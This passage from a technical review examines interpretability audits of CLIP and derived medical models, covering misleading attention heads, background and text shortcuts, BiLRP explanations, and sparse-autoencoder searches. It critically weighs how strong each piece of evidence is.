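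The correction mean-ablates the misleading heads and strengthens the bird heads. GPT-4o, a language model, lists visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, and the method amplifies the part of each bird head's output that lies along those differences. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in percent.

| | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
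| Ablating TextSpan's location heads | 62.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| Ablating the misleading heads | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Strengthening the bird heads | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| Both parts | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Both parts, on random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |

Locate-Then-Correct beats TextSpan on all three models, but mostly because it also strengthens the bird heads. Ablation alone, the like-for-like comparison, is about as good as TextSpan on two models and ten points worse on ViT-L. Although this hardly matters for repairing a classifier, it matters a lot for an audit, because strengthening the bird heads can improve the answers without showing anything about backgrounds.

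The baselines also differ from those of the earlier paper. With TextSpan, ViT-L reached 72.9% in the earlier paper and 61.8% in this one, while zero-shot ViT-H scored 37.2% and 50.3% respectively. Different prompts could explain the difference in zero-shot results. The gap in TextSpan's results may also come from different people choosing different heads, a weakness of the method that Yeo and colleagues point out.

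### Encoding the background or linking it to the bird

When Yeo and colleagues asked CLIP to classify the background instead of the bird, the heads that contributed most to correct answers were different from the misleading heads. Ablating these background heads reduced CLIP's ability to recognise the background much more than ablating the misleading heads did. Ablating the misleading heads also did little damage when CLIP had to name the bird and the background together, as in "a photo of a landbird on ocean". The researchers conclude that the misleading heads encode an association between background and bird, so removing them leaves CLIP's knowledge of both mostly intact.

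Ablating the misleading heads raised worst-group accuracy on all three models, by 7.3 to 12.8 points. The 7.3-point gain, on ViT-L, came from ablating a single head. These gains count against the possibility that the heads have little influence on anything, which would also let them pass the two earlier tests.

The distinction between background heads and association heads also explains some of what TextSpan can miss. On ViT-L, the strongest background head is head 2 in layer 22, the one with labels about parks and subway stations. The association head is head 14 in layer 23. Its top labels are about dogs, soaring birds, swimming fish, bikes and boats, so a person looking for locations would not mark it. On ViT-B and ViT-H, the top association heads have labels such as garden ponds and riverbanks, so the same person would probably remove them along with the background heads.

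Yeo and colleagues studied gender using GenderBias-VL, a set of artificially generated images that shows both men and women in each of 177 occupations. The heads that contributed most to recognising gender also misled CLIP about occupation, whereas for backgrounds the two sets of heads differed. On ViT-L, the main gender head is head 4 in layer 23, with labels that include "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man". Yeo and colleagues suggest that gender and backgrounds differ in this way because a background fills much of the picture, while gender is a property of the person, who takes up less space.

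The association may instead lie in the text embeddings. If the text "lawyer" is closer to images of men, any head that encodes gender will change the lawyer score directly, and no separate head has to link the two. But the same could happen with "waterbird" and water, so this doesn't explain why backgrounds have association heads. In either case, ablating the gender heads removes information about gender, which would be a problem for any task that needs it.

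The effect on bias is harder to interpret than the effect on Waterbirds. For each occupation, the researchers measured the difference in accuracy between men and women. For ViT-B, this difference averaged 74.0 points over the ten most biased occupations and 16.3 points over all occupations.

| Gap between men and women, ViT-B | Ten most biased | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 74.0 | 16.3 |
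| Ablating TextSpan's heads | 42.2 | 11.0 |
| Ablating the misleading heads | 43.9 | 10.9 |
| Both parts | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| Both parts, on random heads | 30.5 | 12.2 |

For the ten worst occupations, applying both parts to random heads reduced the gap more than ablating the heads that encode gender. Random edits also reduced it more on the other two models. Over all occupations, the targeted ablation reduced the gap more than the random edits on every model. However, the gap also shrinks if a model becomes equally bad at recognising men and women, and these results don't include accuracy, so a smaller gap is weak evidence for any particular head.

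Better evidence comes from FairFace, a set of real photos of faces. CLIP ranked the faces by how well they matched descriptions such as "a photo of an evil person", and the researchers measured the gender skew of the top thousand, where 0 is an equal split between men and women. Ablating the heads found on GenderBias-VL, with no further adjustment, cut the skew from 31.3 to 16.8 for ViT-B. It fell less for the other two models, from 30.1 to 26.2 and from 13.3 to 12.0. TextSpan's heads gave identical results on ViT-B and ViT-L, so the two methods probably chose the same heads for those models.

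### Masking groups of patches

Waterbirds images are collages, and the repairs worked much less well on the ordinary photos in CounterAnimal, which contrasts animals in common and uncommon surroundings. Ablating TextSpan's location heads lowered accuracy on the uncommon surroundings, from 66.1% to 62.5% for ViT-L and by one or two points for the other models. Locate-Then-Correct improved accuracy by 1.1 points at most. Location heads may also help CLIP tell ImageNet's 1,000 classes apart, or most of the errors on CounterAnimal may have some other cause.

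*Concept Regions Matter* supports the second explanation, using a method called Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI). CCI works on regions of the image and doesn't need labels for heads:

1. Take CLIP's vectors for the patches and sort them into seven groups of similar patches. A group might cover the bird, the sky or the water.
2. Block CLIP's attention to one group, so that its patches get a weight of zero.
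3. Measure how much the similarity between the image and the text drops.
4. Repeat for each group and draw a heatmap in which groups with larger drops are brighter.

The researchers checked the heatmaps with a deletion test. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with random noise, about 0.5% of the image at a time, and tracked how quickly CLIP's accuracy fell. A smaller area under the accuracy curve means the highest-ranked pixels mattered more to CLIP's accuracy. On ImageNet, the area was 0.181 for CCI and 0.246 for the best of the other methods. For retrieving images from captions, scored by whether the right image was in the top five, the areas were 0.106 and 0.267, respectively.

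CLIP's errors were sorted by cause using CCI and GroundedSAM, a tool that outlines objects in images. An error counts as background-driven if the heatmap for CLIP's wrong answer overlaps more with the background than with the object. GPT-4o then classified the remaining errors by whether the right and wrong classes look alike, as a cheetah and a jaguar do, based on the class names.

CLIP (ViT-B) misclassified 32.1% of the CounterAnimal photos with common surroundings and 46.6% of those with uncommon ones. Background-driven errors were 6.23% of the total in the first set and 7.26% in the second. As a share of all photos, they rose from 2.0% to 3.4%, which accounts for only about a tenth of the difference in error rate between the sets. Confusions between similar classes made up 60.4% of all errors. On this evidence, an accuracy drop on CounterAnimal is a poor measure of background reliance,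 so it is less surprising that removing location heads didn't help.

But the sorting probably misses many background-driven errors, because CCI explains only the wrong answer's score. Suppose an image of a gull in a forest scores 0.30 for "landbird" and 0.29 for "waterbird". Masking the bird lowers these scores to 0.15 and 0.13, while masking the forest changes them to 0.27 and 0.30. The landbird score falls more when the bird is masked, so the method calls the error foreground-driven, even though CLIP would have answered correctly without the forest.

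Results on the paper's own benchmark, COVAR, suggest that this happens often. COVAR contains 33,000 images, made by using an image-editing model to give objects from 33 ImageNet classes 20 new backgrounds each. Human raters gave the edited images 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object, but CLIP's accuracy on them was on average 23.8 points lower than on the original photos. The sorting attributes 15.6% of the errors on the edited images to the background, or about 7.5% of all images. If changing the background caused most of the 23.8-point drop, the sorting missed most of its effect. However, the edits may also have altered the lighting or made the images look artificial, which would explain some of the drop.

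Some individual mistakes are hard to explain by anything other than the background. *Concept Regions Matter* reports that CLIP tends to answer "locomotive", "bullet train" or "freight car" for images with railway tracks, even if the object is unrelated. It also labelled a spider on a beach as a crab. Shrinking the object made CLIP rely more on the background, and background-driven errors rose to 33.9% of all errors.

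### What masking can distort

Many methods hide part of an image behind black patches, blur or noise. CLIP may react to the filler as well as to the missing content, so the explanation depends on which filler the auditor picks. CCI avoids this by blocking attention inside the model, but the deletion test that validates it uses noise, which may cause some of the accuracy loss.

Blocking attention to one group of patches also increases the weights on the others, because a head's weights must add up to 1. If a head gives 60% of its attention to the water and 40% to the bird, masking the water multiplies the bird's weights by 2.5. The change in score therefore reflects both the loss of the water and the larger weights on the bird.

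The choice of layers to mask also matters. The main text of *Concept Regions Matter* describes masking in every layer, but the supplement describes masking only in the last one. By then, patches have exchanged information many times, and the bird's patches may already encode the lake behind it. Masking the lake would then leave part of its influence in place and make the background look less important than it is. The groups may be a smaller problem, as results barely changed when their number varied from three to ten.

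### Whether larger models still rely on such cues

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 publicly available models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. One of its benchmarks, UrbanCars, consists of composite images of city and country cars. Each image has an urban or rural background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. Either the background or the object can conflict with the type of car.

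Larger models tended to be more accurate on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that every larger model did better than every smaller one.) For worst-group accuracy, the correlation was 0.48 on CelebA and only 0.05 on UrbanCars. When two models differed only in size, the larger one's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 4.2 points lower on average. The results varied widely, though, and the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and the smaller one in 13. In one model family, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 34.4% and then rose to 50.4% as size increased.

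Backgrounds are not the main reason for this. The rank correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.49 for images in which only the background conflicts with the car, close to the 0.52 for images without conflicts. It was 0.25 when only the second object conflicts and 0.16 when both do. Larger models therefore tend to classify more images with misleading backgrounds correctly, but they also tend to do better on images without conflicts, and a rank correlation can't show whether the accuracy gap between the two has narrowed.

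In COVAR, three models trained on the same two billion image-text pairs, from ViT-L up to the much larger ViT-bigG, correctly classified between 59.7% and 61.6% of the images with new backgrounds. Multiplying each model's error rate by its share of background-driven errors gives rough estimates of 6.8%, 6.5% and 6.8% of all images. The sorting of errors may undercount those driven by background, but the estimates don't show them becoming rarer as models grow.

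Training data seems to matter more than model size. The number of training images had a correlation of 0.41 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Sarridis and colleagues also report that models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. They attribute this difference to curation alone, which is doubtful because models trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B, another curated dataset of similar size, averaged 49.7%. Smaller image patches helped in six of seven matched comparisons.

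### Grades

TextSpan's finding about location heads reaches *repair*, because removing them improved accuracy on the Waterbirds images with misleading backgrounds more than removing random heads did. The CounterAnimal result shows that this repair is specific to Waterbirds. Locate-Then-Correct's finding about misleading heads also reaches *repair*, because ablating those heads raised worst-group accuracy on all three models, even without strengthening the bird heads. The claim that some heads encode only the link between background and bird has passed an *internal test*.

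The gender finding reaches the *internal test* level. Ablating the heads changed CLIP's occupation predictions and its ranking of real faces, but it isn't clear whether the predictions improved, because there are no accuracy figures for men and women.

CCI's grade depends on the claim. Its sorting of errors is supported by an *internal test*, because the method blocks attention and measures the resulting score. COVAR provides an *input test* for the separate claim that CLIP's answers depend on backgrounds. The study of 194 models is also an *input test*, but a weaker one for backgrounds, because its main measure also reflects the second object and any general preference for one type of car.

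## Text and logos in CLIP and in a chest X-ray model derived from it

CLIP's image embeddings can also be used without its text encoder, for example as the input to a medical classifier. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts in such embeddings by identifying which parts of two images make their embeddings similar. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around him, and researchers use his name for models that are right for the wrong reasons. The study covers chest X-rays, trucks and fish. It later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to BIFOLD, the researchers' institute in Berlin.

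### Splitting a similarity score over pairs of regions

The study uses BiLRP, a method that Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*. BiLRP explains the dot product of two image embeddings. Suppose one can divide each entry of an embedding among the regions of its image, so that region i of the first image contributes aₘ(i) to entry m, and region j of the second contributes bₘ(j). Multiplying out the dot product then gives one term for every pair of regions:

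similarity = Σᵢ Σⱼ R(i, j), where R(i, j) = Σₘ aₘ(i) bₘ(j)

In a hypothetical example, embeddings have two entries, the first mostly for lettering and the second for trucks. In one photo, a logo contributes (3, 0) and a truck (1, 1), so the embedding is (4, 1). In another, a logo contributes (2, 0) and a truck (0, 2), so the embedding is (2, 2). The photos' similarity, measured by the dot product, is 4 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 10. The pair of logos contributes 6, the pair of trucks contributes 2, and the first truck paired with the second logo contributes the other 2. Most of the similarity therefore comes from the logos, although both photos show trucks.

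Dividing up the entries is hard because a deep network doesn't simply add up its regions. BiLRP uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from one entry and works backwards. At each layer, LRP divides a unit's score among the units that feed into it, roughly in proportion to their contributions, until it reaches the pixels. BiLRP does this for every entry of both embeddings and combines the results with the formula above. Kauffmann and colleagues then merge pixels into patches and draw lines between the pairs of patches that contribute most.

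Eberle and colleagues prove that the parts add up exactly to the similarity for one type of network, provided it has no bias terms (constants that most trained networks include). They also trained a small network to count matching digits in two sequences, a task where the right explanation is known, and BiLRP came closer to that explanation than three simpler methods. The result is less certain for other networks because LRP essentially replaces each computation with a linear approximation, as the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) points out. BiLRP also doesn't change the image, so unlike region masking, it doesn't measure how the score changes when a region is removed.

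As with any heatmap, a person has to name what BiLRP highlights, for example by calling the places where the lines end "text" or "face". This can be easy, as when Eberle and colleagues found that two frames of a football video were similar partly because of a corner flag. It is harder with letters in the corner of an X-ray, which might matter only for their brightness or position.

### Annotations on chest X-rays

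The X-ray audit concerns PubMedCLIP. Eslami, de Melo and Meinel (2021) fine-tuned CLIP to make this model in *Does CLIP Benefit Visual Question Answering in the Medical Domain*, using more than 80,000 captioned images from medical articles, including X-rays, ultrasound and MRI scans. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on PubMedCLIP's embeddings to detect COVID-19.

To imitate the start of the pandemic, when there were few images of the disease, they merged two sets of X-rays. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collected the first between 1992 and 2015, and all of its images are negative. The second, from GitHub, has 342 positive and 193 negative images. On the test set, the classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative images) was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but on the GitHub images alone its balanced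 accuracy fell to 75.2%, and it labelled 40% of the negative ones as positive.

The 40% figure is imprecise because the test set has only 25 negative GitHub images. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 59%, though even 23% would be a serious problem in a diagnostic tool.

All the positive images came from GitHub, so an image's source is a strong predictor of its label. A classifier that recognised only the source and called every GitHub image positive would get all 70 positives and 45 of the 70 negatives in this test set right, for a balanced accuracy of 82.1%. Most of the 88.6% is therefore achievable without any information about the disease.

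BiLRP traced the similarity between pairs of positive images to text-like annotations on both images. LRP heatmaps of the classifier also highlighted annotations, and negative predictions relied on marks in the upper right corner. The marks on NIH images were fairly uniform, and Kauffmann and colleagues infer that the GitHub negatives were often misclassified because their marks didn't match.

This is plausible, but the accuracy figures would be much the same if the classifier recognised GitHub images in some other way. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast were shortcuts in COVIDx, another open collection of COVID-19 X-rays. The GitHub negatives may also just be harder to classify, for instance if they show other lung diseases.

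Painting over the annotations and rerunning the classifier would help to separate these explanations. Neither the preprint nor its supplement reports such a test. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran a similar test on the original CLIP with web images. When they erased all the text in images, the average similarity between image and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing areas shaped like the text in other images lowered it only to 0.326, so the text itself mattered. PubMedCLIP may well have inherited this sensitivity, but captioned web images are very different from X-rays.

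The finding about annotations is therefore *named only*. Kauffmann and colleagues counted images by source, not by whether they had text on them, and never changed the text. The broader claim that such classifiers depend on an image's source has better support. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) had already found in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that COVID-19 classifiers relied on confounding factors and failed on images from new hospitals. They blamed the way researchers had assembled the training data, and Kauffmann and colleagues deliberately assembled theirs in a similar way.

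The later study adds the claim that the problem exists in PubMedCLIP before anyone trains a COVID-19 classifier. To support this claim, the researchers plotted the embeddings so that similar ones lie close together. The clusters matched the source of the images better than the diagnosis, which fits the claim but again doesn't isolate the effect of text.

### A logo on garbage trucks

For the truck audit, Kauffmann and colleagues used the eight truck classes in ImageNet, which include fire engines, pickups and garbage trucks. They trained linear classifiers on the embeddings of four models with similar image encoders. Two of these were CLIP and a supervised model trained on ImageNet's labels. The other two, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, are trained without captions to give similar embeddings to different crops of the same image.

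For two photos of garbage trucks, BiLRP traced CLIP's similarity score to a logo with lettering in the lower left corner. With SimCLR and Barlow Twins, the similarity came from the trucks. Researchers already knew that supervised classifiers could use this logo. They also knew that CLIP relies on a Chinese watermark to recognise ImageNet's "carton" class, a finding that *SLANT* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2024) cites from earlier work.

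Unlike the X-ray audit, this one included a direct test by intervention. The researchers inserted a similar logo into all 400 test images, which shouldn't change the kind of truck shown. They also tried to repair the model by removing the feature maps that responded most to text in an early layer of CLIP. (A feature map is the output of one learned filter across the whole image.) The table gives accuracy in percent.

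| | Original photos | With logo |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| CLIP without five text-responsive maps | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Supervised model | 83.8 | 83.2 |

(The supplement's prose gives 86.6% for CLIP on the original photos, but the tables in both the paper and the supplement give 85.0%.)

CLIP's 4.5-point drop in accuracy amounts to only 18 images, but with the logo, 43 of its 78 errors (55.1%) were other vehicles misclassified as garbage trucks, compared with under 15% of errors for the other models. The other models' accuracy barely changed, so the logo wasn't hiding anything important. The experiment lacks a control patch of the same size without letters, which would show whether CLIP's classifier reacts to the text or to the logo's colours and shape.

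Removing a single feature map raised accuracy on the photos with logos to 83.8%, and removing five or ten raised it to 85.0%. Removing twenty lowered accuracy to 81.2% with or without the logo, presumably because some of those maps carry information about trucks. The researchers didn't compare this with removing random maps, but that would be unlikely to have such a specific effect. The logo finding passes an *input test* and reaches *repair*.

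This finding concerns CLIP and the trained classifier together, however. The classifier could learn from ImageNet's photos that this logo goes with garbage trucks, as long as the logo was prominent in CLIP's embeddings. Zero-shot CLIP might not associate the two at all. Sparse autoencoders have revealed other failures caused by text in images, including some in zero-shot classification.

### People holding fish

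The fish audit used 16 ImageNet classes, from goldfish to great white sharks. Some species appear mostly in photos of anglers holding their catch, so a person in the photo helps predict the species. In pairs of coho salmon photos, BiLRP traced CLIP's similarity scores to human faces. It traced the scores of SimCLR and Barlow Twins to people's bodies, whereas the supervised model relied mainly on the fish.

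To test whether this mattered, Kauffmann and colleagues used an object detector to find the test photos containing people. They reweighted the classes so that a species with more than ten such photos counted as if it had ten. The reweighting made a person's presence much less useful for guessing the species. The supplement also reports accuracy on photos without people.

| Accuracy (%) | All photos | With people | Without people |
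|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised model | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

CLIP lost 2.7 points on the photos with people, but the supervised model, which seems to rely on the fish, lost 2.0. After the reweighting, the photos with people count as at most 160 images, so the 0.7-point difference corresponds to about one image.

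The reweighting also affects the figures. Every photo either has a person in it or doesn't, so a model's accuracy on all photos should lie between its accuracies on the two subsets. But all four models did worse on both subsets than overall, so reweighting must have lowered at least one of the subset figures, perhaps because it gave less weight to species that are easy to recognise.

The logo test is much better evidence about CLIP because it compares the same photos with and without the cue. The fish test compares different photos, and a fish in someone's hands may be smaller, partly covered or at an odd angle. Editing the anglers out of the photos would be closer to the logo test, as would adding an angler to photos of goldfish and checking whether CLIP's classifier labels them as salmon.

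The evidence is stronger for SimCLR and Barlow Twins, but neither is a vision-language model. When they misclassified a photo with people in it, they chose one of the six species most often photographed with people more than 70% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the supervised model. The finding for CLIP is *seen in the data*. People appear more often with some species, and the heatmaps suggest that CLIP's classifier uses human faces, but the accuracy figures don't confirm that it depends on them.

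### The training objective and the training data

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that shortcuts like these come less from the data than from the learning algorithm. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, and printed words and faces often help with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to match crops of the same image, so a large person in the centre is useful and a small logo in a corner is not. The truck audit supports part of this argument. The researchers trained all the classifiers on the same labelled photos, but the logo misled only CLIP's, so the difference must come from the encoders.

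But CLIP's encoder differs from the others in its training data as well as its objective. Lin and colleagues kept CLIP's objective and changed the data, which is one way to separate the effects of the two. They first examined LAION-2B, a public set of two billion image-text pairs from the web, and found that in about a third of the pairs, at least one word of the caption was printed in the image. They then removed every image in which they detected text, applied some other quality filters, and trained a new CLIP model on the rest.

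Researchers measured how well a model reads by printing single words on blank backgrounds and computing the similarity between each image and the same word as text.

| Training data | Image-text pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B, images with text removed | 107 million | 0.163 |
| DataComp, another web collection, unfiltered | 128 million | 0.268 |
| OpenAI's data for the original CLIP | 400 million | 0.317 |
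| LAION-2B | 2 billion | 0.368 |

Scores from different models aren't strictly comparable, because the similarity between an unrelated word and image can differ from model to model. But the gap between the first two rows is large, and size can't explain it. Poor overall performance in the first model can't explain it either, since its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 52.6%, against 17.6% for the DataComp model. So the data have a large effect on how strongly CLIP responds to text, even when the training objective stays the same.

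The training objective still matters, because printed words help with matching captions only when the model is trained on that task. The two causes can also reinforce each other. LAION's creators used the original CLIP to discard image-caption pairs with low similarity, and CLIP gives higher scores to images that contain the words of their captions. The training data for later models therefore partly reflect the original CLIP's bias toward images containing text.

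For the X-rays and trucks, the labelled data matter too, because a linear probe learns to use a logo or an annotation only if that cue predicts the label in the training images. The claim that the objective matters more than the data is too strong for these examples, but it is reasonable to say that the objective makes some cues much easier for a classifier to learn.

Kauffmann and colleagues also recommend fixing the encoder rather than each classifier built on it, so that every later use benefits. That makes sense for classifying trucks, but other tasks need the text. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, another vision-language model, on three million pairs without text in the images. It scored 13.7% on questions that required reading text in a picture, compared with 15.4% after training on a random sample of the same size. Its accuracy on general questions hardly changed (71.2% and 71.1%).

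## Red backgrounds in a skin-cancer classifier built on CLIP

Comparing pairs of photos, as in the truck and fish audits, is practical for a handful of classes, but Dreyer and colleagues built a search that covers all of ImageNet. They used a sparse autoencoder to split CLIP's image representation into features, then estimated how much each feature adds to each score. They found more than 220 failures in CLIP. They also applied the method to a skin-cancer classifier and found that its answers depend on how red the image is.

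### A feature's contribution to one score

The autoencoder works on the class token after the last layer of the image encoder, just before the normalisation and projection that produce the embedding. Its 30,000 features get their names from the classes of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. The score for each label is its similarity to the feature's most activating images minus an empty prompt's similarity to the same images. The subtraction doesn't change which label scores highest, but a negative score means the empty prompt fits the images better than the label does.

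A common way to connect a feature to an output is the Logit Lens, which comes from research on language models. For CLIP, it is the similarity between the feature's direction v and the text embedding t, so it is the same for every image. Dreyer and colleagues instead estimate the effect of removing the feature from one particular image, using its activation (a) times the slope of the score (y):

contribution ≈ a × ∂y/∂a

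If v has length 1 and x is the image embedding, this works out to

(a / ‖x‖) × [sim(v, t) − sim(v, x) × sim(x, t)]

The full formula has another scaling factor for the normalisation step. The first term in the brackets is the Logit Lens score. The factor in front makes the contribution depend on how active the feature is. The subtracted term lowers the contribution when the image already matches the text and the feature makes up much of the embedding.

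The toy bird classifier shows the difference. Its text embedding for "landbird" is (−0.6, 0.8) and its forest feature points along (0, 1), so the similarity between them is always 0.8.

| Image | Embedding | Feature-text similarity | Estimated contribution | Actual drop on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull near a few trees | (3, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Gull in a forest | (3, 4) | 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
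| Landbird in a forest | (−3, 4) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 |

The similarity would give the forest the same importance in all three images. The estimate distinguishes the first two but fails on the third, where the embedding matches the text perfectly. The score is at its maximum there, so the slope is zero, even though removing the forest would lower the score by 0.40. CLIP's similarities between real images and captions are usually closer to 0.3, so the estimate shouldn't fail this badly in practice.

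### Deletion and insertion tests

To check the estimates, Dreyer and colleagues took 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes. In the deletion test, they set the ten highest-ranked features in each image to zero one by one and tracked the image's similarity to its class name. A good ranking makes the similarity fall quickly. In the insertion test, they started with every feature at zero and restored the highest-ranked ones first, so a good ranking makes the similarity recover quickly.

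Ranking features randomly did worst on both tests. Ranking them by activation alone was also unreliable. In the two largest models, the most active feature sometimes contributed nothing to the class score or lowered it. The Logit Lens did better than activation alone but worse than activation times slope.

The paper's main text describes activation times slope as consistently the best method, but the results in its appendix are more mixed. Multiplying the activation by the Logit Lens score worked about as well for deletion but often did worse on insertion. Integrated gradients, which averages the slope over several intermediate steps, generally did better when many features were deleted, but it takes about ten times as much computation with the ten steps used in the paper.

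Every method that averages contributions over reference images did much worse when the researchers used random photos instead of photos of the class in question, and the plain Logit Lens then did best. An auditor who wants to know which features matter for "melanoma" therefore needs images of melanomas.

These internal tests of the ranking method support using it to choose candidates, but they don't check whether any feature has the right label.

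### Two ways to search for unexpected features

The first search rule looks for features that contribute a lot but match none of the expected labels. Dreyer and colleagues used the ImageNet-21k names as the expected labels and found features for clip art, video game graphics, US states, watermarks, car logos and the letter O or digit 0. They measured activation instead of contribution, keeping each feature whose activation averaged more than 3.0 over its top 20 images. This avoids choosing a prompt, but their deletion tests show that a very active feature may not affect the output, so these findings are *named only*.

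Many features are also hard to name. In ViT-L, 17,455 features were active often enough to study, and for most of them the top images had little visibly in common. The more active a feature was, the clearer it tended to be, with a correlation of 0.75.

The second rule looks for features that contribute more than usual. For each class and feature, Dreyer and colleagues computed the average contribution μ and the standard deviation σ over about 200 images of that class. They then looked at images from other classes that scored nearly as high, and flagged a feature if

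z = (contribution − μ) / σ > 3

Suppose a feature for machinery contributes 0.001 on average to the "crane" score of photos of the bird, with a standard deviation of 0.002. In a photo of a building site it contributes 0.021, so z is 10 and the rule flags it.

The cutoff of 3 makes most sense for scores with a bell-shaped distribution, where only about one in 740 would exceed it by chance, but contributions from sparse features are mostly zero. If a feature contributes 0.01 in two of 200 class images and nothing in the rest, μ is 0.0001 and σ is about 0.001. A contribution of 0.0032 in a new image would then be flagged, though it is less than a third of what the feature contributed in two ordinary images of the class. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a large enough sample would also justify the cutoff, but more images only make the average more precise and don't change the shape of the distribution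 that each new score comes from. The flags are best treated as a shortlist, and the researchers did review them by hand.

### The 220 failure cases

The search on CLIP's ViT-B/16 model revealed four kinds of failure. To measure them, Dreyer and colleagues collected the misleading images in which a flagged feature was strongly active, then calculated the probability that CLIP scores a random real image of the class higher than a random misleading one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. The last column below gives the average change in this probability when they replaced a short class name with the full name in several sentence templates.

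| Kind of failure | Cases | Change with fuller prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings, such as "crane" | 76 | +0.151 |
| Compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 | +0.055 |
| Text in the image | 21 | +0.117 |
| Spurious correlations | 57 | −0.005 |

Two-thirds of the cases concern the meaning of the prompt. If a user types "crane" and CLIP returns a machine, the result matches a legitimate meaning of the word. Only the last two types are the kind of shortcut a concept audit is meant to find. The test set for spurious correlations also includes 50 shortcuts known from *Spurious Features Everywhere*, and it isn't clear whether the count of 57 includes them.

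Fuller prompts helped with ambiguous words, which suggests the wording was at fault. They made no measurable difference to spurious correlations (standard error 0.012), so better wording is unlikely to fix those.

Dreyer and colleagues checked the individual cases only by inspecting them by hand and measuring separability. They didn't edit the images or remove the flagged features to see whether the scores fell. The separability test is also partly circular, because they had selected the misleading images for their high scores. Other CLIP models also failed on these images, so the failures aren't limited to the model used for the search. Larger models did better, though some also had different training data. CLIP certainly gave these images high scores, but the proposed reasons remain *named only*.

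### Text prompts and linear probes

Dreyer and colleagues used the same images to compare CLIP text prompts with linear probes trained on ImageNet embeddings. The probes handled ambiguous words and text in images better, but the prompts were more resistant to spurious correlations.

Both results make sense. A probe doesn't use the word "crane", so the word's two meanings can't affect it. But it can learn any coincidence in ImageNet's labelled photos, while a text prompt can only use associations already in CLIP.

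The way the researchers chose the images should put both text prompts and a probe trained on ImageNet at a disadvantage. The images from their own search were selected because they had misled text prompts, and the 50 known shortcuts are artefacts of ImageNet. Reporting results for the two sources separately would show whether text prompts still do better on the images selected for misleading them.

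### Making skin-lesion photos redder

In the skin-cancer audit, as in the X-ray audit, Dreyer and colleagues examined a linear probe on a medical version of CLIP, this time WhyLesion-CLIP, a model for images of skin lesions. They trained the probe on 3,629 images of melanoma and 4,000 of other lesions from ISIC 2019, a public collection of magnified skin photos. They also trained a new sparse autoencoder on three years of ISIC images.

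Two of the features that contributed most to "non-melanoma" answers responded to red or pink. On average, they accounted for 4.9% and 2.8% of the total relevance. Dreyer and colleagues describe both as background artefacts and tested them by making the test images redder.

| Accuracy (%) | Original images | Reddened images |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 80.5 | 59.9 |
| Non-melanoma | 68.1 | 82.8 |

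Adding red to the images shifted the classifier's answers from "melanoma" to "non-melanoma", as expected from the attributions. The classifier missed about 21 more of every 100 melanomas, which is a serious change for patients. The average of the two accuracies fell by only about three points, so this average alone would have nearly hidden the effect.

The edit doubled the red value of every pixel, up to the maximum of 1, so it changed the lesion as well as the background. If the skin has a red value of 0.8 and a dark lesion has 0.3, they become 1 and 0.6. The lesion becomes lighter as well as redder and stands out less from the skin. That could matter because a dark lesion is a recognised warning sign. The Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), a University of Washington article on an earlier audit, reports that all five classifiers examined relied partly on medically accepted signs,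 including darker pigmentation and a greater number of colours. WhyLesion-CLIP's probe may have missed some reddened melanomas because they no longer looked dark. Adding red while keeping the overall brightness constant would test this.

### Red skin and red lesions

The edit also reddened both the skin and the lesion, and only the skin's colour is clearly irrelevant. Dreyer and colleagues say that redness in the lesion can be a valid sign of melanoma. They cite a medical article on amelanotic melanoma, which has little dark pigment and can look pink or red.

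Redness can also be a valid reason to answer "non-melanoma". *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025), which includes an earlier audit by an overlapping team, treats red skin as spurious in its list of skin-lesion concepts. But it counts cherry angiomas, which are harmless growths of blood vessels, as valid evidence against melanoma, and milky-red globules as valid evidence for it. A feature that responds to red anywhere in the image can't be classed as valid or spurious until someone checks where the red is. Reddening only the skin around the lesion, and then only the lesion, would show how much the probe relies on redness in each area.

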